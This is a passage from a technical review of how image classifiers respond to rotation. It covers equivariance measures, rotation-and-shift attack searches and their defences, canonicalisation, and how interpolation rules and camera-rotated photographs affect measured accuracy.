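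Some changes also do not affect CKA at all. If interpolation weakened every feature by 13 per cent, the relative error would be 0.13, but CKA would be exactly 1 because it does not depend on overall scale. Subtracting the averages also removes any change that is the same for every image. For other changes, the fall in CKA is roughly proportional to the square of the change. *AttnDiff* proves that if the table changes by a fraction ε of its size, 1 − CKA is at most 2ε², so a 5 per cent change lowers CKA by at most 0.005. Interpolation changes most features a little and, as Schlesinger and colleagues explain, leaves the similarities between images almost intact.

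The relative error reflects all these changes, but it does not separate the error caused by the network from the error caused by resampling. Computing g′f(x) at 114.6 degrees requires another interpolation, because the rotated feature map no longer lines up with the grid. Schlesinger and colleagues therefore treat 0.134 as the interpolation floor for this measure. After subsampling, aliasing adds to the error.

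Features that vary little can still matter for a task. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) removed principal components, the independent directions in which features vary, from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random starting weights. The similarity measure CKA reached that threshold only after they had removed 97 per cent of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the features had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

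### Equivariance learned from rotated images

A network without built-in rotation symmetry can learn some of it from augmentation, the addition of transformed copies of images to the training data. Schlesinger and colleagues trained several kinds of network with and without random rotations, ten times each, and compared their last layers. Augmentation raised CKA on most tasks, including image recognition, but not on colouring black-and-white photographs, which they suggest depends more on texture than on position. The test rotations for images were quarter turns, which need no interpolation, so familiarity with interpolation blur cannot fully explain the gain.

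Studies disagree about how deep into the network the effect reaches. Bruintjes and colleagues trained one seven-layer network on upright digits and another on digits rotated by random quarter turns. The networks' rotation equivariance differed visibly only in the late layers. Even the network trained on upright digits had learned rotated copies of the same features in its early layers.

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) found effects over more of the network. Its equivariance score measures how well a linear rule can recover the spatial layout of the original features from that of the transformed ones. Its invariance score also requires the layout to stay in place. The paper tested a ResNet-18 on small photographs with random combinations of rotation by up to 15 degrees, slight shifts and slight changes of size. Training with such transformations raised the equivariance score in the deeper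 layers from about 0.45 to 0.62. It also raised the invariance score at every depth, from about 0.28 to 0.41 in the deepest layer.

These scores also have a floor. When Lin and colleagues transformed feature maps directly, which should count as perfect equivariance, the score was only guaranteed to exceed 0.85. The gap between an early-layer score of 0.95 and a perfect 1 could therefore come mostly or entirely from resampling, although the floor would be closer to 1 for the milder transformations in the main tests. The increase from 0.45 to 0.62 is more informative because both networks faced the same kind of resampling. Schlesinger and colleagues add that the score drops when rotation mixes channels, as in steerable networks.

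Learned symmetry can be good enough for a task. Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on photographs and trained it further on MNIST digits rotated by any angle. It misclassified 1.14 per cent of new rotated digits, compared with 2.28 per cent for Cohen and Welling's group-convolution network and 0.68 per cent for a steerable network. Pretraining gave the transformer far more data, so this is more a comparison of two ways to get a good classifier than of two designs.

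Learned symmetry also weakens on unfamiliar images. Gruver and colleagues found higher equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and even higher errors on microscope slides and retinal photographs, which looked very different from the training data. The gap was similar for convolutional networks and transformers. Many medical classifiers start from networks trained on everyday photographs, so a low error on those photographs is weak evidence that the error will be low on slides.

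### Internal errors and changed labels

A network can have perfectly equivariant features and still change every label when the image rotates. Suppose a two-class network's scores for "cat" and "dog" swap whenever the image turns by 90 degrees. The swap is an orthogonal transformation, so the CKA between the original and rotated scores is 1, even though every predicted label changes. CKA does not measure whether the network's final step assigns the same label after the features are transformed.

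CKA can also be low when no labels change. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that moving the features of a single image far enough can push CKA almost to zero while the classes remain just as separable. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari and colleagues, 2022) found more generally that CKA can often be manipulated without substantially changing what a network does.

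In trained networks, rotation equivariance also differs between the inner layers and the output. Among six ImageNet models, Bruintjes and colleagues found that the convolutional networks ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3 had the most rotation equivariance in their inner layers and the least in their final layer. The vision transformer had little in its inner layers but was among the most equivariant in its final layer. Before pooling, rotation equivariance had little correlation with accuracy. *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Motyka, 2022), an earlier version of the study, found a strong correlation only after pooling. Accuracy was measured on ordinary test images, so even this correlation does not show how often rotation changes the predicted label.

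Layer measurements are more useful for finding where an error starts, such as in a strided layer that fails at quarter turns, than for predicting whether a label will change. Whether an image's label changes depends on how far its top score leads the next. An average over many images, such as LEE or CKA, does not show which images have a lead small enough for the label to change.

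## Attack experiments: searching for the angle that fools a classifier

The most direct way to find out whether rotation can change the label a classifier gives an image is to try many angles. Researchers call this an attack because it imitates an opponent who chooses the rotation. Even without an opponent, the result shows how much harm an unlucky camera angle could do. Fawzi and Frossard showed in 2015 that small rotations and shifts could fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways of searching in a study that first appeared in 2017 and reached its final form in 2019, and many later tests copy their design.

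### Testing 775 versions of each image

The attack may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shift it by up to roughly 10 per cent of its width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs 299 pixels wide. Engstrom and colleagues searched this range in three ways.

The grid search measures worst-case accuracy over 775 versions of each image, made by combining 31 angles, two degrees apart, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts. The worst-of-10 search tries ten random combinations of angle and shifts and keeps the one on which the classifier performs worst. The gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Computing that direction requires the network's weights, whereas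 the other two searches need only its outputs.

The targets were a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, all with standard training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random rotation | 95.7 | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Worst of 31 rotations | 71.0 | 24.7 | 45.0 |
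| Worst of 25 shifts | 89.8 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Worst of 775 combinations | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, a random rotation lowers accuracy by 17 points, and the worst rotation for each image lowers it by 68. A quarter of the images were classified correctly at all 31 angles. If errors fell independently across images and angles, with a 75 per cent chance of a correct answer each time, only about one image in 6,000 would have been. The errors were therefore concentrated on some images, though far from completely. Most images were misclassified under only a few of the 775 combinations, but a sizeable minority were misclassified under a fifth of them or more.

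Rotations and shifts do much more harm together than separately. On MNIST, the classifier misread 28 per cent of the digits under some tested rotation, 10 per cent under some tested shift, and 73 per cent under some combination of the two. Even if the first two groups did not overlap, they would account for only 38 per cent of the digits. At least a third of the digits therefore failed only when the attack used both a rotation and a shift.

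### Why gradient search fails

Gradient search is the standard attack with pixel noise, where the attacker changes each pixel value very slightly. For rotations and shifts it is remarkably weak:

| Search over rotations and shifts | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random try | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
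| Full grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the gradient for 200 steps did no better than a single random guess. On CIFAR-10, this method would have put the network's worst-case accuracy at 63 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift for a few images and found many separate peaks, most of them low. Suppose the loss for one photograph has a low peak at 4 degrees, where the predicted label is still correct, and a high one at −22 degrees, where it is wrong. A search that starts at 9 degrees and moves toward higher loss stops at 4 degrees, because every small step away lowers the loss. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction.

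The loss also has peaks when an attack changes individual pixels, but earlier experiments found that most of them are about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that low peaks are such an obstacle when searching over rotations and shifts because there are only three parameters to adjust, compared with 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

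Interpolation may add to the roughness. As the angle changes, each source point moves from one block of four pixels to the next, and the slope of its bilinearly interpolated value jumps each time.

For 50 random ImageNet photographs, Engstrom and colleagues recorded whether a network classified the image correctly at each tested angle. The angles that fooled the network often formed several separate groups, with correct answers in between. A network that is right at 10 and 30 degrees can therefore be wrong at 20, so testing only the ends of the range is not enough.

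A recent experiment outside classification shows the practical danger of a weak search. In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) tested a system that locates a landing aircraft from a camera image. A neural network marks the four corners of the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position. Rolling the camera does not move the aircraft, so the calculated position should stay the same.

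On 100 images with mirrored borders, gradient search over the roll angle did no better than random search. A global search method found angles that caused larger errors at every range from ±2 to ±30 degrees. When the aircraft was less than 2,600 metres from the runway, global search needed rolls of only about 15 degrees to make the estimated position wrong by more than a kilometre in 90 per cent of images. For most distances, gradient search did not reach that failure rate even at 45 degrees, the limit of the experiment. Testing with gradient search alone would therefore have overestimated how much roll the system tolerates.

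The gradient becomes more useful if the attack can also warp the image locally. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) let the attack shift each pixel's source point slightly and independently. These thousands of extra parameters made the plotted loss much smoother. But the resulting image is warped as well as rotated, so a wrong label does not show that any rotation alone would have fooled the network.

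### Failures between the grid points

A grid search gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy because it can miss failures between the tested angles. Random search misses more. If 5 per cent of the allowed combinations fool the network on some image, ten random tries will fail to find any of them 60 per cent of the time.

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) compared the 775-point grid with one of 7,500 points, using images 32 pixels wide. The finer grid lowered accuracy only slightly. This result does not carry over to large images, where the gaps between grid points span more pixels. A two-degree step moves the midpoint of a side by about half a pixel on a 32-pixel image, but by five pixels on a photograph 299 pixels wide, and neighbouring shifts in the ImageNet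 grid are 12 pixels apart.

A grid can also contain fewer distinct tests than it has points. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests several transformers on cyclic shifts, in which columns that leave the image on one side return on the other. One test uses 169 shifts in half-pixel steps. Some of the networks are invariant to whole-pixel shifts by design, so shifts that differ by whole pixels are the same test for them, and the 169 shifts reduce to four distinct cases. According to the paper, these networks would probably lose more accuracy at other fractions of a pixel.

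Testing a grid of angles can guarantee the correct label between them only if we know how fast the scores can change with angle. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. If the tested angles are two degrees apart, every angle in the range is within one degree of a tested one. If the margin also changes by at most K per degree, then a margin above K at every tested angle guarantees the correct label throughout the range. With K = 0.3, for example, margins of 0.5 would be enough for this guarantee, but margins of 0.2 would not.

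*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea to search more efficiently. Its program, GeoRobust, tests the centre of the allowed range, divides the range into thirds and tests the new centres. It then keeps dividing the parts that could still contain the worst case, either because the margin there is already low or because the part is large and little explored. If the margin has a finite K, the search will eventually reach the worst case. Theau and Ducoffe later adapted GeoRobust for the landing system.

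After a limited number of tries, GeoRobust also estimates how much lower the margin could go, using the steepest change found so far as K. The true K could be larger, so the estimated limit is not proven. It can also be loose. For a ResNet-50 under combined rotation, shift and scaling, accuracy was 54 per cent on the worst cases found, while the estimated lower limit was 31 per cent.

For rotation alone, such refinements make little difference, because a single angle is easy to search thoroughly. Most of the difficulty comes from combining rotation with other changes. Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with a dense grid search and many random tries on a ResNet-50 with 74 per cent clean accuracy. With rotations of up to 20 degrees, all three searches reduced accuracy to 58 per cent. When shifts and scaling were added, random search reduced it to 49 per cent and the other two to 46 per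 cent.

### Lost corners and artificial borders

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether the lost corners or the black border fill could explain the failures.

The researchers placed each image on a larger black canvas before rotating it, so that no content was lost, and trained new networks on images padded in the same way. With padding, accuracy at the worst rotation fell from 24.7 to 12.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 45.0 to 23.8 per cent on ImageNet. It should have risen if lost corners had caused the failures, so missing content is not the main cause. Rotation still introduced something new to these networks, though, because the edge between picture and canvas had always been upright in training.

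The other control filled the gaps with mirrored content instead of black. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy after one random rotation and shift from 60.8 to 66.4 per cent, so the black border had caused some of the average loss. Worst-case accuracy did not improve; it was 5.4 per cent with mirroring and 8.1 per cent with black borders. In the main experiment, a network with the same clean accuracy scored 2.8 per cent with black borders, so differences of a few points mean little here.

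The border matters more after training on rotated images. A CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations with black borders kept 59.9 per cent worst-case accuracy on black borders but only 40.6 per cent on mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored borders scored 54.0 per cent on mirrored borders and 41.5 per cent on black. Up to 19 points of the apparent robustness depended on a border that no camera produces. Training with a random mixture of the two borders gave 57.0 per cent on black and 52.6 per cent on mirrored, each within 3 points of the network trained on that border alone.

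Neither control removes interpolation, so blur could still explain part of the accuracy loss under rotation. Blur should play no role in the ImageNet shifts, because the five tested values (0, ±12 and ±24 pixels) are whole pixels and need no interpolation. The worst shift still lowered accuracy from 76.0 to 60.4 per cent. On CIFAR-10, however, two of the five values are ±1.5 pixels, and bilinear interpolation blurs the most at half-pixel shifts.

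### Training and voting against the attack

The obvious defence is augmentation with random rotations and shifts from the attack's range. A stronger version draws ten random transformations of each training image, finds the one with the highest loss and trains on that. This approximates training on the true worst case, and takes about six times as long as ordinary training. The table shows accuracy under the full grid of 775 combinations:

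| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 95.8 | 58.9 | 32.9 |
| Training on the worst of 10 | 97.3 | 69.2 | 52.8 |
| Worst of 10, plus voting | 97.0 | 77.3 | 56.5 |

Random augmentation almost solves the problem for digits but barely helps on ImageNet. The ImageNet network's clean accuracy fell 10 points to 66.0 per cent, below its 68.6 per cent on randomly transformed images. Its accuracy under the worst shift fell from 60.4 to 45.7 per cent even though its training had included shifts, so something besides exposure to the transformations also changed. Training on the worst of ten transformations kept clean accuracy at 76.1 per cent and raised accuracy at the worst rotation from 45.0 to 61.1 per cent.

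Voting works at test time and needs no new training. The software makes several random copies of the image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5 per cent, and returns the most common label. It helps when the network already handles rotated images fairly well. With networks that had no special training, it lowered worst-case accuracy on MNIST from 26.0 to 18.8 per cent and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.6 to 80.4 per cent. An attacked image is also interpolated twice, once by the attack and once by the voting. The best CIFAR-10 result, 81.5 per cent, came from voting with a network trained on the worst of ten rotations from a wider range, up to 40 degrees.

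Yang and colleagues improved the training further by adding a penalty whenever the network's probabilities for an image and its transformed copy differed. This raised accuracy under the same 775-point grid from 71.2 to 77.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 90.4 to 92.7 per cent on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Training on the worst of ten also slightly increased clean accuracy on SVHN, with or without the penalty. House numbers already appear at various small tilts, so learning to ignore tilt helps with ordinary test images too.

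Under attack, a group-convolution network with built-in quarter turns kept only 16.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.5 per cent for an ordinary ResNet. The low figure is consistent with the exactness proofs because the attack rotates images by at most 30 degrees, so it never uses a quarter turn. With random rotations in training, the group-convolution network reached 71.6 per cent and the ordinary one 58.3 per cent. Adding the penalty to the ordinary network's random augmentation raised its accuracy to 73.5 per cent, so training made up for its lack of built-in symmetry.

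Another defence from Yang and colleagues gives a rare indication of how much resampling reduces accuracy. They trained a separate network to estimate how the attack had rotated and shifted an image, so that software could undo the change before classification. When the software transformed the attacked image back, worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.9 per cent. When they instead subtracted the estimate from the attack's own rotation and shift, and applied only the small remainder to the original image, accuracy was 83.1 per cent.

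The alternative needs the original image, which a deployed system would not have, but it isolates the loss from transforming twice. Both versions used the same classifier and estimator, and the gap between them was 38 points. This gap includes the effects of the second interpolation, the content lost in the first transformation and the extra black areas. An imperfect reversal may also contribute, because applying the opposite rotation and shift restores the position exactly only if the software also reverses the order of the two steps.

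### Robustness to pixel noise does not carry over

Many defences against attacks train networks on images with the most harmful pixel noise. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether such networks also withstand rotation. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network was correct at every tested angle for 21.0 per cent of images, compared with 24.7 per cent for the standard network. But the noise-trained network was also less accurate on upright images. Of the images each network classified correctly when upright, about 26 or 27 per cent stayed correct at every angle, so noise training made little difference to rotation robustness by this measure.

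On MNIST, noise training also left worst-case accuracy under rotation alone nearly unchanged, at 72.0 per cent compared with 71.0. But it lowered accuracy under the worst shift from 89.8 to 34.1 per cent, and under the full grid from 26.0 to 1.2. Combining noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate losses. Wang and colleagues found the same lack of transfer on ImageNet. Under their combined attack, an Inception-v3 network scored 28.2 per cent with normal training and 30.6 with noise training, and the noise-trained network also had slightly higher clean accuracy.

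*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that in one artificial task, robustness to small noise and robustness to slight rotations or shifts are nearly mutually exclusive. Each image has one reliable pixel and many weakly informative ones. A classifier that relies on the reliable pixel withstands small noise, but a slight rotation or shift can hide that pixel among the others. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, it can end up in 49 places. A classifier that adds up the weak pixels is unaffected by their positions, but small noise on all of them can reverse the total. Real photographs are far more redundant, so the proof shows that a conflict is possible but not how strong it is in practice.

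Sun and colleagues add that the conflict depends on the type of spatial change. On three datasets, stronger noise training improved accuracy against local warps but tended to reduce it against rotations and other transformations of the whole image. However, they used a gradient search to measure accuracy against these whole-image transformations, so some of the networks may have been weaker against rotation than reported.

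### Transformers and later networks

Vision transformers became serious competitors to convolutional networks after Engstrom's study. They might be sensitive to small movements that push an object's parts across patch boundaries. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept Engstrom's 31 angles but used a denser grid of nine horizontal and nine vertical shifts, up to 16 pixels, giving 2,511 combinations.

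The attack found failures in both transformers and ResNets. Transformers with patches of 16 by 16 pixels were about as robust as ResNets of comparable size, while those with patches of 32 by 32 were clearly less robust. The test always combined rotations with shifts, so the results do not show which of the two caused the models with larger patches to do worse.

Wang and colleagues later put numbers on the comparison. They attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and changes of size of up to 10 per cent. Some of the results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

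| Network | Clean | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 54.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.0 | 54.2 |
| Vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | 75.6 | 23.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| Swin transformer | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| BEiT transformer | 83.8 | 56.4 |
| BEiT transformer, large | 85.6 | 65.6 |

Large patches are again a disadvantage, but here the ordinary transformer with 16-pixel patches does worse than the ResNets. BEiT, which is trained on unlabelled images to fill in hidden patches, does better than the ResNets, so training seems to matter at least as much as the choice between convolutions and patches. Wang and colleagues report that networks with more weights tend to be more robust, but there are large exceptions. Swin, for example, has more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50 and scores 19 points lower under attack.

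Newer searches have focused on shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cut a 224-pixel square out of a 256-pixel image and moved the cut by whole pixels, as if the camera had turned very slightly. A one-pixel shift could change the predicted label for about 7 per cent of images with DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer, and 14 per cent with a ResNet-50. When the search could move the cut by nine pixels, the shares rose to 16 and 30 per cent. Whole-pixel shifts need no interpolation or border fill, so resampling cannot explain these failures, although a little new scenery enters at the edge.

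Redesigning a network can remove much of this weakness. In the cyclic-shift tests of *Alias-Free ViT*, two ordinary transformers lost 25 and 14 per cent of their accuracy under the worst shift, while versions redesigned to limit aliasing lost 2 per cent or less. Neither of these studies rotated the images, and the 2026 rotation search tested a landing system instead of a classifier, so none of the three updates the rotation figures above, which describe networks from 2017 to 2023.

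## Controlled comparisons: separating the rotation from the resampling

An attack on a stored image rotates and resamples it in one step, so a wrong label could come from either. Researchers have separated the two by changing the interpolation rule while keeping the rotation fixed, by rotating data that have no pixel grid, and by rotating the camera instead of the stored image. Gandikota and colleagues made the first two comparisons, using the same idea in both.

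### Turning every picture to a standard angle

In canonicalisation, software rotates each input to a standard orientation and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Gandikota and colleagues call this orbit mapping because it picks one member of each orbit.

For images, the software sets the orientation using the gradient of the brightness u. The gradient ∇u(z) is a vector that points in the direction in which brightness rises fastest at the point z, and its length is the rate of that rise. Let Z be a region that rotation leaves in place, such as a circle around the centre, and let m(u) be the average of ∇u(z) over Z. The software turns the image until m(u) points straight up.

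Suppose g turns the picture anticlockwise by θ. Each gradient moves to a new place and turns by θ. The region Z stays the same, so the average only turns:

m(gu) = R(θ) m(u).

If m(u) has direction β, measured anticlockwise from the horizontal, the software turns the original by 90° − β and the rotated copy by 90° − β − θ. The copy had already turned by θ, so both end up as the same picture. For example, if m(u) = (3, 4), then β is 53.1° and the software turns the original by 36.9°. If the copy was rotated by 20°, the software turns it by another 16.9°. Any classifier applied after this step is exactly invariant to rotation for continuous pictures, even if it never trained on a rotated one.

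The proof requires m to be nonzero. A picture that looks the same after a half turn has m = −m, so m is zero and no orientation is preferred. Gandikota and colleagues note that the computed average is rarely exactly zero, but that its length determines how stable the method is. If resampling adds an error of length e to m, the direction can be wrong by up to arcsin(e/|m|), which is about 6 degrees when e is a tenth of |m| and 30 degrees when e is half of |m|. When e is larger than |m|, the result can point in any direction.

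On a pixel grid, the software first blurs the image slightly, then interpolates bilinearly between pixels and averages the gradient over two circles with radii of 5 and 40 per cent of the image width (1.6 and 12.8 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image). Estimating the gradient from differences between neighbouring pixels made the method less stable.

Canonicalisation does not determine which way is upright. It may turn two photographs of cars to different orientations, so the classifier still has to recognise cars at many angles. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, canonicalisation lowered clean accuracy from 94.0 to 88.0 per cent.

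### One set of rotations, three interpolation rules

Gandikota and colleagues then rotated the CIFAR-10 test images through the full circle in one-degree steps, using nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation in turn. The table gives worst-case accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Clean | Nearest | Bilinear | Bicubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
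| Random rotations | 85.5 | 45.5 | 44.7 | 50.5 |
| Adversarial (worst of 10 rotations) | 69.3 | 37.0 | 50.2 | 49.7 |
| Canonicalisation | 88.0 | 34.6 | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Canonicalisation and random rotations | 85.4 | 66.2 | 71.1 | 76.4 |

Within a row, only the interpolation rule changes, so the differences come from resampling. For canonicalisation without augmentation, changing the rule shifts the score by 40 points. Adversarial training is slightly ahead of canonicalisation under nearest neighbour but 18 points behind under bilinear, so a paper that tested only one rule could have found either defence better.

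The damage from resampling also depends on training, and a network is apparently most accurate with the interpolation method it was trained on. The network in the second row was trained on random rotations that used nearest neighbour, PyTorch's default. Its average accuracy was 80.5 per cent on nearest-neighbour rotations but only 76.0 on bilinear ones, although bilinear interpolation generally preserves an image better. Adversarial training used bilinear interpolation, and that network averaged 61.7 per cent on nearest-neighbour rotations and 68.5 on bilinear ones.

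Canonicalisation adds a second interpolation to every rotated test image. When Gandikota and colleagues applied canonicalisation only at test time to the network trained on random rotations, worst-case accuracy under bilinear interpolation rose from 44.7 to 52.2 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 85.5 to 79.3 per cent. They suspect clean accuracy fell because the network had never seen doubly interpolated images. Training with canonicalisation brought it back to 85.4 per cent.

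In theory, a canonicalised network loses no accuracy when images are rotated, so any loss must come from the grid, the border or the unstable angle estimates they cause. Under bicubic interpolation, accuracy averaged over all angles is 86.6 per cent, only 1.4 points below clean accuracy, but worst-case accuracy is 13.5 points below. About one image in seven is classified correctly when clean but misclassified after resampling at one or more of the 360 angles tested.

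The pattern is similar on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. With canonicalisation and bilinear test rotations, clean accuracy was 71.2 per cent, average accuracy was 71.6 per cent and worst-case accuracy was 58.8 per cent. Without canonicalisation, worst-case accuracy was 8.1 per cent.

The standard CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, had an average accuracy on rotated images of 35.1 per cent under nearest neighbour and 42.8 under bicubic, compared with 94.0 on upright images. Switching to bicubic therefore recovers about 8 of the 59 points lost under nearest neighbour. Bicubic interpolation also does some damage, so the full effect of resampling is larger than 8 points, but these results don't suggest that resampling causes most of this network's errors.

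Canonicalisation also combines well with networks that are already exact at quarter turns. One such design runs the network on four copies of the image, a quarter turn apart, and pools their features, which takes four times the computation. With canonicalisation and training rotations that used all three interpolation rules, it reached worst-case accuracies of 70.2, 82.7 and 84.3 per cent under nearest, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, and a clean accuracy of 91.1 per cent.

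*Beyond Nearest Neighbor Interpolation in Data Augmentation* (2025) varied the interpolation rule used on training images and found a measurable effect on two other tasks, segmentation and object detection. Bicubic interpolation gave the best detector on both detection datasets, but the best rule for segmentation depended on the dataset and the quality measure.

*Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021) found that the choice of interpolation mattered much less for smooth random warps. It repeated its measurements with bilinear and Gaussian interpolation, and the results differed only when the warp moved pixels very little. This is plausible, because blur makes up much of the total change when the movement is tiny. But both methods blend neighbouring pixels, and the comparison did not include nearest-neighbour interpolation, which caused the largest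 losses for the canonicalised networks.

### The same idea without a grid

A point cloud is a list of coordinates, so it can be rotated without interpolation or cropped corners. Gandikota and colleagues used point clouds to test canonicalisation where its assumptions hold.

The software moves the centre of the points to the origin and finds their principal axes, the perpendicular directions that capture most of their spread. It then turns the object so that these axes line up with the coordinate axes. An axis can point either way, so the method fixes its direction by a rule about signs. The classifier was PointNet, a standard network for point clouds, and the data were ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional objects. The test used 256 rotations, made from 16 angles in each of two directions. Accuracies are in per cent:

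| Training | Clean | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.15 | 10.37 | 0.09 |
| Random rotations | 72.13 | 72.39 | 35.91 |
| Alignment | 74.12 | 74.12 | 74.12 |
| Alignment and random rotations | 72.84 | 72.84 | 72.84 |

With alignment, the three accuracies agree to the last reported digit. On images, the corresponding method left a gap of 9 to 19 points between clean and worst-case accuracy even with random rotations in training. The contrast supports Gandikota and colleagues' explanation that discretisation and the border cause the remaining failures on images.

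The first two rows show that a classifier can fail badly on rotated inputs even when no pixels are resampled. Without alignment, rotation reduced PointNet's worst-case accuracy from 86 per cent to almost nothing. Training on random rotations restored its average accuracy, but its worst-case accuracy was still only half that average.

The two experiments differ in more than the grid. One uses flat pictures and the other uses solid objects, which can turn in more ways. The networks also differ, as do the rules for choosing an orientation. Principal axes may be more stable than an average gradient even before any resampling. The point-cloud test also rotates the same list of points each time, whereas a second scan of the same chair would record different points and could give slightly different axes. So the control shows that canonicalisation is exact when rotations are exact, but it doesn't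 show how much of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 is due to interpolation and how much is due to the border.

### Turning the camera instead of the file

A camera pointed at a turned object samples the scene directly in its new orientation. Gandikota and colleagues observe that such a photograph is discretised only once, and that interpolation artefacts are more common in augmentation and worst-case tests than in these photographs. If so, tests that rotate images digitally overstate how often classifiers fail in use. Two earlier studies of surface textures had already compared photographed rotations with digital ones.

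In *Evaluation of robustness against rotation of LBP, CCR and ILBP features* (2011), Fernández, Ghita and colleagues photographed 48 granite tiles of 12 commercial varieties. They mounted the camera on a lit dome that could turn to nine angles between 0 and 90 degrees. They also rotated the 0-degree photographs by the same angles in software and kept only the central square, which contains no border fill. The classifier compared each test image with upright training images and returned the variety of the most similar one.

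The study measured similarity with hand-made descriptors. A local binary pattern (LBP) records which of a pixel's eight neighbours are at least as bright as the pixel, giving one of 256 codes. The descriptor counts how often each code occurs in the image. Improved LBP (ILBP) instead compares all nine pixels with their mean. Turning the texture by 45 degrees shifts each code cyclically, much as a quarter turn shifts the maps in a group convolution. A Fourier transform of the counts can remove the effect of that shift, making the descriptor rotation-invariant.

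The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the basic LBP and the Fourier version of ILBP:

| Descriptor | Rotation by | 0° | 5° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LBP | Camera | 87.5 | 90.6 | 53.8 | 49.6 |
| Basic LBP | Bilinear | 87.5 | 31.7 | 25.4 | 49.0 |
| Basic LBP | Bicubic | 87.5 | 46.5 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
| Invariant ILBP | Camera | 97.4 | 98.6 | 87.3 | 97.2 |
| Invariant ILBP | Bilinear | 97.4 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 97.4 |
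| Invariant ILBP | Bicubic | 97.4 | 70.7 | 54.1 | 97.4 |

At 45 degrees, rotating the camera lowered the basic descriptor's score by 34 points, a loss due to the descriptor itself. Rotating the image file with bilinear interpolation lowered it by another 28 points, a loss due to the software rotation. For the invariant descriptor, the two losses were 10 and 45 points, so a digital test alone would have suggested that the invariant design hardly works.

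At 90 degrees, the software and camera results are within a point of each other. At 5 degrees, the software results are very poor, even though the texture has barely moved. Fernández and colleagues explain that interpolation smooths away the finest detail, which these descriptors depend on. They also expected some loss at 45 degrees even with the camera, because its square pixels sample a diagonal texture differently.

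Kylberg and Sintorn (2016), in *On the influence of interpolation method on rotation invariance in texture recognition*, objected that the granite photographs contained visible JPEG compression artefacts, which software would have rotated along with the texture. Compression can't explain why bicubic interpolation did 22 points better than bilinear at 5 degrees, but it may have contributed to the gap between the results for software rotation and those for rotation captured by the camera.

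They therefore built a new test from losslessly compressed raw camera files. It has 25 classes, mostly fabrics, seeds and grains. The camera turned in steps of 40 degrees, so no test angle was a quarter turn, while the surface and the lamps stayed still. For comparison, they rotated the upright photographs with nearest-neighbour, linear, cubic, B-spline and Lanczos interpolation. The Lanczos rule approximates the ideal sinc function over six pixels in each direction of the grid. For each class and orientation, they cut 100 squares of 122 by 122 pixels from a disc visible at every angle.

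With only upright images for training, rotating images by Lanczos or B-spline interpolation gave about the same accuracy as turning the camera. Nearest-neighbour, linear and cubic interpolation gave lower accuracy for all eight descriptors. The descriptors scored between 95.4 and 99.6 per cent on upright textures, and their mean accuracies across the eight other orientations ranged from 52.0 to 90.4 per cent, though the table of means omits the rotation method. Lanczos and B-spline interpolation were only modestly slower than linear interpolation, taking 1.27 and 1.45 times as long respectively.

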